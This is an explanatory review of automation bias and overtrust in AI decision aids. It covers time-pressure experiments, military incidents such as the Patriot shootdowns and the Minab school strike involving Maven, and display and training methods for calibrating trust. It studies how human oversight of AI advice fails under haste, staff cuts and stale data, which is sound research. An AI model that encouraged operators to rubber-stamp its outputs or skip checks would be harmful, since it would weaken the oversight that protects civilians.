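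*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* describes a virtual-reality study designed to rule out the possibility that people followed the robot because they thought the experiment required it. A robot shows participants around a campus building, tells them they can go anywhere, and later explains that they can leave by any exit. In a second building, it gets lost twice before a gunman attacks. For some participants, the robot then switches off so that researchers can see what people do without advice. For the others, it tells them to hide and then tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the gunman, although they have seen other people escape through closer ones. Early findings suggest that participants take the attack seriously and behave much as people did in the physical evacuations.

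Visitors may also follow a building's emergency robot because they reasonably assume it has information they lack, such as where the fire is. Earlier navigation errors weaken this assumption but don't show that the robot is wrong about the fire. Because fear, hurry and smoke occur together, it is also hard to tell how much of the effect comes from lack of time.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

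In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether knowledge of AI protects people from automation bias. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but either way the experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

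Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to be the most vulnerable, because they know enough to feel confident about it but not enough to recognise its limits. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The results fit this prediction. After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with more background and 16% for those with the most.

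The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it appears. Switching includes changing a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower rate can mean that people rejected good advice. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly. And the average respondent had good reason to take advice, because they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, even with no time limit and a clear view of the aircraft.

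Overall, respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Random advice on a question with two answers contradicts the respondent about half the time, so if people rarely abandoned an answer that the adviser supported, they changed their answer in roughly 46% of disagreements. That is not far below the rates in the drone missions.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets switched in 14% of rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI improved the cadets' judgment.

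A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. People who are better at a task should change their answers less often, whatever they think of AI. The comparison of switching rates doesn't adjust for this difference. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widespread.

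The cadets' response to the description of the adviser is better evidence of calibration. They switched nearly twice as often when the survey described it as extensively tested, while the civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Skill at recognising aircraft can't easily explain this. But the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right in the experiment, so the cadets were trusting a claim about testing that they couldn't check.

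Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference between how the cadets responded to the AI and to the human analyst. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result among 62 U.S. military cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice from a partner, although this experiment did not vary time pressure.

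### How could haste increase reliance?

The most obvious reason is that people check less. Accepting the machine's answer saves an operator from gathering and weighing the evidence, and this shortcut becomes more tempting as time runs out. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes emergency clinicians as often relying on such shortcuts because they have many decisions to make and little time or information.

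Even an operator who tries to check the agent may fail under a heavy workload. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that the stress of a time limit narrows perception and reduces vigilance and working memory. An operator in this state might look at the radar screen and still miss the detail that contradicts the agent.

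Time pressure can also strengthen anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer and adjust too little, because people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner. It should therefore make operators rely on the machine more when the machine answers first, and less when they answer first, since they then anchor on their own answer.

Finally, operators may resist a machine less if they feel it shares the blame. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with or without AI advice. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds per decision, then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. By time limit, the average was 73.3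 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds.

An earlier study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), also found that people felt less responsible when they worked with an AI. Neither result shows that shared blame leads to over-reliance. In the Belgian experiment, participants attacked in 96% of the rounds where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of the moral dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these rates, and they don't report how often participants followed the AI's advice. Their experiment suggests that time pressure and working with an AI slightly weaken the feeling of responsibility, but it does not show whether this changes decisions.

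### What happens when researchers vary the time?

Swaroop and colleagues ran two experiments in which online participants acted as doctors for sick aliens and worked through a set of logical rules to find the best medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation with the question, while others had to answer first and could then revise. Under time pressure, a clock counted down from 60 seconds on each question and turned red at zero, but participants could still answer after that.

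The first experiment had 159 participants, who worked with and without the clock in alternating five-minute blocks. When the recommendation came first, over-reliance was 51% without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But participants who had worked with the clock kept working in much the same way without it, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

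In the second experiment, 316 new participants therefore worked either with or without the clock for the whole 20 minutes. Over-reliance is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants followed, including in cases they would have got wrong on their own. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point for accuracy.

| | Over-reliance, no clock | Over-reliance, clock | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, clock |
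|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Person answers first | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| No AI | – | – | 66% | 51% |

Time pressure clearly increased over-reliance when the AI answered first. The increase was smaller when the person answered first, and Swaroop and colleagues call it marginal. This fits the idea that people anchor on an early recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people given more time were less influenced by the AI's recommendation.

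However, more over-reliance doesn't necessarily make the AI harmful. Time pressure lowered accuracy by 15 points for people without an AI, but by only about 3 points for those with one. Under time pressure, participants who saw the recommendation first were also about as accurate as those who answered first, and they took 41 seconds per question instead of 55. For an operator with little time, following a fairly good agent more often can be reasonable, even though it means accepting more of the agent's errors. It would be a bad choice if the agent's rare errors did much more harm than its ordinary ones.

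If the carry-over in the first experiment also happens in practice, a crew that has learned to work fast during an attack may not go back to careful checking once the pace drops. This is a guess, though, because the participants were solving puzzles and had no reason to stay alert for a second attack.

### Where time pressure reduced reliance

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguished the time people had to study a problem before giving a first answer from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of the initial study time depended on the task.

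Cao and colleagues found that people generally stuck to their first response, as anchoring on one's own answer would predict. Changing an answer takes time, so a hurried person keeps the one they have. Haste can therefore lead people to ignore correct advice as well as accept wrong advice. Emergency dispatchers have ignored correct alerts from a machine, though not necessarily because they were in a hurry.

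The same distinction may explain why Swaroop and colleagues found a small increase in over-reliance among people who answered first. Their participants were under time pressure in both stages. People are less certain of a rushed first answer, which gives them more reason to switch, but a rushed second stage gives them less time to do so. Over-reliance could therefore rise or fall depending on which stage is more rushed.

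In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, time pressure raised the average weight they gave to AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. This supports the concern that people rely more on AI when rushed, but the effect was modest, and relying more on advice is a problem only when the advice is wrong.

Salatino and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that tested much shorter times. In 2022, Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Time pressure hurt performance with or without a decision aid, so over-reliance can't explain all of the harm. Still, people who had the aid agreed with many of its wrong recommendations. In 2024, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission.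 Participants caught fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer followed the AI less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues found the reverse pattern. However, people who choose to take longer may differ from people whom an experimenter gives more time, and the slow answers may have come from participants who already doubted the AI. Participants with more at stake also tended to defer more to wrong advice, though this was only a trend. If the effect is real, operators will not automatically become more sceptical of a machine because a decision is important.

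### When the advice arrives

An AI teammate can also change the order of events by giving its advice sooner or later. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, varied this timing in a virtual-reality drone task with 17 people. As the drone approached an object at dusk, a marker appeared over the object, and participants had about 2.5 seconds to decide whether it was a target. The marker turned red or blue to show the AI's judgment, at once in some blocks and roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later in others.

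When the AI was wrong, participants were right 50.2% of the time with instant advice and 61.1% with delayed advice. Baker and colleagues attribute this to "blind compliance" with the instant AI. That seems too strong, because people who complied blindly would have been wrong on nearly all of these trials, and participants with instant advice were right on half of them.

The comparison also mixes timing with reliability, because the instant AI was right 78% of the time and the delayed one 90%. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, since people would normally trust the more reliable AI more and so suffer more from its errors. But the delayed AI made only about 15 errors in each participant's 150 trials, which leaves little data. Participants may also have answered some of those trials before the colour appeared, so the AI had no chance to mislead them. The delay would then protect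 people by letting them act without the AI rather than by helping them weigh its advice.

Baker and colleagues then combined the participants' individual answers into simulated teams. When the AI was wrong, teams of eight reached 100% accuracy with the delayed advice but only about 74% with the instant advice. Adding people corrects errors only if they make different ones, and the instant advice tended to mislead many participants on the same trials. Second and third opinions may therefore help much less than expected when everyone in a crew sees the same wrong label at the same moment.

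## What have real military operations shown about reliance on machine advice?

In the laboratory, researchers control when the machine is wrong and record whether people follow it. After a real accident, investigators have to reconstruct both, often from the memories of people whose careers are at stake. They also look almost only at failures, because a crew following correct advice doesn't prompt an inquiry. One of the few famous successes came in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human to control nuclear weapons have someone like him in mind.

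Accidents therefore can't show how often people rely too much on machine advice, but they reveal causes that experiments usually leave out, such as old data, missing staff and orders to hurry.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, identification and weapons. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

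The data in Aegis did not support this. A military inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined the system's tapes, which showed a plane climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. One sailor had reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airport and picked up another aircraft there. Someone checked the airline timetable but missed the flight. The crew radioed warnings, but the airliner did not answer. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

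Fogarty's team thought that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. They also concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. That makes the case closer to disuse than to overtrust, since Aegis had the correct altitude and the officers believed one another instead. The displays made altitude harder to check, because the large screens left it out and someone had to read it off a small one and call it out. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel on a ship within range of enemy aircraft.

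### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can engage aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They checked for a friendly identification signal and got none, most likely because the Tornado's transmitter had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

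The British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad and did not reflect the weapons Iraq was likely to use. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the air traffic around them. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but with little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing course would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

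On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and criticised its largely automatic operation and the training of operators to trust the software. The board also noted that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. A crew could therefore have good reason to doubt an alarm even if the system was almost always right about aircraft.

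Of the older cases, this one fits overtrust best. But the Army had taught the crew to trust the system, and they had neither the identification signal nor the wider air picture, which might have contradicted it, so the failing was hardly theirs alone. Waiting would also have been the wrong choice if the missile had been real.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported on Lavender, a system that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. Six anonymous intelligence officers described its use in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

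According to these officers, the army approved wide use of the list after checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that about 90% were correct. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Keating, citing the same reporting, writes that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" even though the system made errors as much as 10% of the time.

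If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Checking the target's sex could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but it could not distinguish a male civilian from a militant.

The army rejected this description, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that the target met the conditions of international law and army orders. No published inquiry has settled which account is right.

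Even if the officers' account is accurate, "overtrust" describes only part of what happened. The commanders had measured an error rate of 10% and went ahead knowing it, so they had decided how many mistaken killings to accept. An operator with perfectly calibrated trust could have carried out the same policy. The checks were also short because of the length of the list and the demand for targets, whereas the Patriot crew believed a missile was a minute away. Commanders could have slowed the pace here.

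### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Accounts of the death toll differ. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) puts the toll at at least 168. KEYT reports that Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 adults.

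American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in those first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines drone footage, satellite images and intelligence reports. Maven lets staff plan a strike in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. It also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest and did not create targets directly.

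### An old record of the site

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of the base. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, the wall between them went up between 2013 and 2016. Air Force Times notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media. Yet American databases still listed the site as a military facility. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a source who said that U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

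The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but Bloomberg described the findings in September 2026, based on interviews with officials involved. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, relays that at least some analysts had noticed the changes to the site, but that the information never entered the main targeting database. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds from Bloomberg's report that a 2018 satellite image already showed a football pitch and playground markings, and that an analyst spotted the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

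The title of Erfan's article overstates the findings, which list reliance on AI as one of three causes. The others were the outdated intelligence and a cut of roughly 90% in the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm, which left fewer than 20 people. Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Staff also had little time. An order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg's sources said that personnel had drastically less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though this doesn't measure the time spent on each check, because many people worked in parallel and some of the preparation came earlier.

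### Was the school strike a case of overtrust?

Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. If that expectation led them to look less carefully, they made an omission error, as the medical students did with the faulty prescribing software.

CNN's sources gave a different account, relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials repeatedly ignored these for the sake of "expediency", which contributed directly to the strike. On that account, people under pressure to move quickly disregarded a machine's correct warning, which is nearly the opposite of overtrust.

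Both accounts could be true. The alerts may have come from a system other than Maven, or they may have warned about the age of many records without flagging anything odd about this one. An alert that appears on hundreds of old records is easy to dismiss, just as crews learn to dismiss false alarms. The unpublished inquiry could show which staff saw which warnings. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the failure was due to trust in Maven.

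Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. A reviewer who had only the outdated record, and did not compare new satellite photographs with older ones, would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. An analyst working from the same record without AI might well have approved the strike. A correct database entry would probably have prevented it, whether or not anyone trusted Maven too much.

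Maven still mattered, even though the record was bad. The worked example of radar tracks showed that a person improves on a machine only by knowing something the machine doesn't. In this case an analyst had that knowledge years in advance, but it never reached the people who approved the target. A larger team with more time might have compared the photographs or searched for the school online. Maven made it possible to approve a long list of targets without doing either, and the staff cuts removed the people whose job was to object.

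Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the U.S. government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. That judgement concerns the military's duty to check its targets, so it would apply equally if a person had drawn up the list.

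### The military's position and the changes to Maven

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human made the final decision about the school. But EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

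These statements are compatible. Maven was a decision aid in the sense used earlier, and a person had to approve the strike. Approval makes someone answerable for the strike, but it doesn't show that they had the time or information to find the error. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

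The military has been slow to give its own account. A U.S. official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military very quickly had evidence that the school's location had been hit. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and an official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the military had not formally accepted responsibility by late September.

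Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. These checks should find evidence such as a website or a playground.

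Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases on its own. If an analyst again records a change in a disconnected system, the wrong entry will remain, and the new checks will have to catch it each time the site is considered as a target. The checks could also lead to new omission errors. Staff who once wrongly assumed that Maven would flag stale data now have better reason to assume it, and may look less carefully at targets it hasn't flagged. Whether the changes help overall depends on how many bad records the system catches and how much less checking people do.

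Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. That may be changing, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes Palantir as focusing on civilian protection. Small changes to Maven could have large effects, because more than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

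### A false report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the U.S. military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. Officials believed the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. They had an intelligence report from an analyst who had used AI, but the report misidentified the cargo, and one source called the report "entirely false". Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one source believed the incident had "almost started a war".

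Keating calls this apparently a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but CNN's account omits how the analyst used the AI and how the error came to light, which one would need to know to judge. The analyst would fit the definition if they accepted a fabricated cargo list over contrary evidence, but not if they asked a sensible question and passed on a wrong answer that nobody could have checked. No time limit was reported for the analyst's work either, so haste may have had nothing to do with the error.

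Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty behind their data. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where its data came from. Her explanation also fits officers further up the chain. One who planned the boarding may have seen only a colleague's report, and could have overtrusted the AI without knowing it was involved.

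In this case somebody caught the mistake before the boarding. Because the ship was at sea, the military had hours or days in which new information could arrive, whereas the Patriot crew had a minute.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

The airliner, the school and the ship are single events, so they cannot show whether AI makes operations more or less dangerous overall. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, tried to examine more strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) covers the early years of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the later Maven Smart System. Project Maven's software searched drone footage for people and vehicles, and reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson.

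Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after it. The figures are in the article *The Intercept* published with Airwars, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reproduces them. The deaths per strike below are calculated from these figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
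|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, a small enough change that it could easily be due to chance.

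A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Maven's effects from those of other changes around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Looser rules could explain both the additional strikes and the higher rate of harm. Maven might have increased the harm by finding more targets, or it might have prevented some deaths that the new rules would otherwise have caused. Changes in how well local media and residents reported casualties could also have affected the recorded numbers.

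Shabibi's more careful conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This weakens the case made by Maven's advocates, but it doesn't show that Maven increased harm. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same place and under the same rules, but the number of strikes that used it is classified.

The records also contain nothing about what operators saw or checked, so researchers can't use them to measure overtrust. A strike in Syria shows why that missing information matters. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and took off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim and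 never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was about who was inside, and knowing how accurately the software detects vehicles would not have helped the commander avoid it.

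## Which displays, cues and training bring trust into line with reliability?

An operator who knows only how accurate an agent is overall can't tell whether it is right in a particular case. Researchers have tried to help by showing operators the agent's reasoning or confidence, warning them when they rely on the agent at the wrong moment, changing when its advice appears, and training them beforehand.

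Some of these methods improve people's decisions. Others only raise reported trust, or change how often people rely on the agent without making them right more often. The table compares five methods that researchers have tested on people.

| Method | Decisions | Reported trust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the agent's plan, reasons and forecast | Better | Higher | No extra time in one experiment, more in a repeat |
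| Warn people who rely on a failing agent | More manual checks, but no significant gain in accuracy | Not measured | About 2 seconds more per check |
| Make people answer before they see the advice | Fewer bad recommendations followed, similar accuracy | Not measured | 14 seconds more per question |
| Train teams to share information early | Better | No significant change | Faster |
| Train teams to expect the agent's mistakes | No significant change | Higher on one question | No significant change |

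### Showing what the agent is doing and why

In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed situation awareness-based agent transparency, a model of what an agent should show its operator. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The model has one level of information to support each of these.

- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and plan.
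- Level 2 covers why, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty.

For example, an air-defence agent might show that it plans to engage an aircraft because the aircraft is approaching without answering radio calls, and that it expects to intercept it in 30 seconds. An operator who knows that the calls went out on the wrong frequency can then see that the agent's reason is poor. If the display showed only the plan, the operator could not connect that knowledge to the agent's decision. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of experiments based on the model, likewise argues that operators can correct an agent's planning only if they can see which constraints it considered.

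Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested this with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best and a second-best plan. Participants completed eight missions with basic plan information, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight that also included its forecasts and uncertainty. In each set of eight, the agent was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

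Participants performed better and reported more trust as the display showed more information. They were best at accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones when the display showed all three levels. Their workload and response times did not increase.

People have a strong reason to read an agent's explanations when the agent is wrong in three missions out of eight. Many real agents will be wrong much less often, and an operator who has read a hundred sound explanations in a row may stop reading them. An experiment with 24 missions per person can't show whether the benefit would last over such a long run.

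The effect on response time is also less certain than this result suggests. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment after moving most of the extra information into text and sliding bars below the map. Performance was again best with the most information, but this time people took significantly longer to respond. In an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed them down and increased their workload. A crew with ten seconds to decide should probably assume that reading an explanation will take some of that time.

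More information can also make decisions worse. In an experiment that the review describes, an agent called RoboLeader recommended convoy route changes to people who were busy with several other tasks. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and how old the information was, such as one hour.

Showing only the reason made participants less complacent and improved their choice of route. When the display also gave the age of the information, participants did about as badly as those who saw no reason. Yet both of these groups reported more trust in the agent than the group that saw only the reason, so choosing a display by reported trust would have meant rejecting the best one.

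The age of information can be crucial, as the outdated record of the school in Minab showed. But people who see that a fog report is an hour old still have to work out whether the fog has probably cleared, and the review suggests that this ambiguity caused the trouble. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both the original and the proposed route, the agent's reasons seemed to harm people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

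Other experiments mainly found that people understood the machine better. People who worked with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad understood its behaviour better, and trusted it most, when they could see its plan, reasons and forecasts. Also showing its uncertainty brought no further gain. These results show that people took in the information without extra workload, but not that they made better decisions about when to rely on the robot.

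### Stating the agent's confidence

A percentage takes less time to read than an explanation. An agent's stated confidence is statistically calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. For example, predictions given 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. Calibrated trust, by contrast, refers to the operator's attitude toward the agent.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, define statistical calibration relative to a way of sorting cases into groups. An agent is calibrated for a set of groups if, within each group, its confidence in a label equals the share of cases that really have that label:

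confidence in a label = P(label | group)

How useful calibrated confidence is depends on how the tracks are grouped. An identification agent that is right about 95% of airliners and 60% of small drones, and meets equal numbers of both, could report 77.5% confidence for every track and still be perfectly calibrated overall. Reporting 95% for airliners and 60% for drones would also be calibrated, and much more useful.

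An agent's overall accuracy is useful to know, but it can mislead an operator who has already formed an opinion. In the worked example of radar tracks, an agent that was right 80% of the time was right in only 63% of its disagreements with the operator, which are the cases where the operator has to decide whether to accept the agent's answer.

The operator's doubts may deserve more or less weight than the agent's stated confidence implies, depending on where they come from. Suppose the agent labels 100 tracks hostile with 80% confidence, 80 of them are hostile, and the operator doubts 25 of the 100. If the doubts come from radio conversations that the agent can't hear, perhaps only 10 of those 25 tracks are hostile, and the operator should overrule the agent. If the doubts come from misreading a faint radar return, perhaps 20 of the 25 are hostile, and the operator should defer to the agent.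 The agent is perfectly calibrated and displays 80% in both cases, so to use the figure well, the operator has to know how reliable their own doubts are.

Nalisnick and colleagues describe a remedy that Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez derived in theory, which is to calibrate the agent's figures separately for each level of the person's confidence. For the radio conversations, the agent would give 40% for the tracks the operator doubts and 93% for the rest. But the operator would have to report their confidence before seeing the agent's figure, which takes time and attention.

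Experiments also suggest that better-calibrated confidence scores are not enough. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to perform better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed away from its true accuracy. Cao and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which showing the AI's confidence for each case improved the calibration of people's trust but not their performance. We would expect this result if people learned when the AI was unsure but knew little that could make up for it.

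A program could combine the agent's and operator's opinions instead of leaving this to the operator, but Nalisnick and colleagues proved that common methods have limits. One method uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to merge the agent's confidence with the operator's answer. The program receives only the answer, such as "friendly", without the operator's level of certainty, which is useful information. The method also assumes that the agent's and operator's errors are independent. As the agent improves, this assumption fails and the merged probability becomes less well calibrated.

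Another method uses a program to send each case to either the operator or the agent, depending on which does better on that kind of case. The program can't fully learn this if the operator relies on information that the program doesn't receive, such as radio conversations.

### Warning people who rely on the agent at the wrong moment

People can stop noticing a display that is always on. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested a warning that appeared only when a person's behaviour suggested overtrust.

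Their program inferred people's trust in the agent from their choices, without asking them about it, on the assumption that people hand over a task only when they expect the agent to do it better than they would. If the agent was in fact less reliable than the person at that moment, the program counted the choice as overtrust. It gave a warning when the current choice and at least one of the previous two counted as overtrust.

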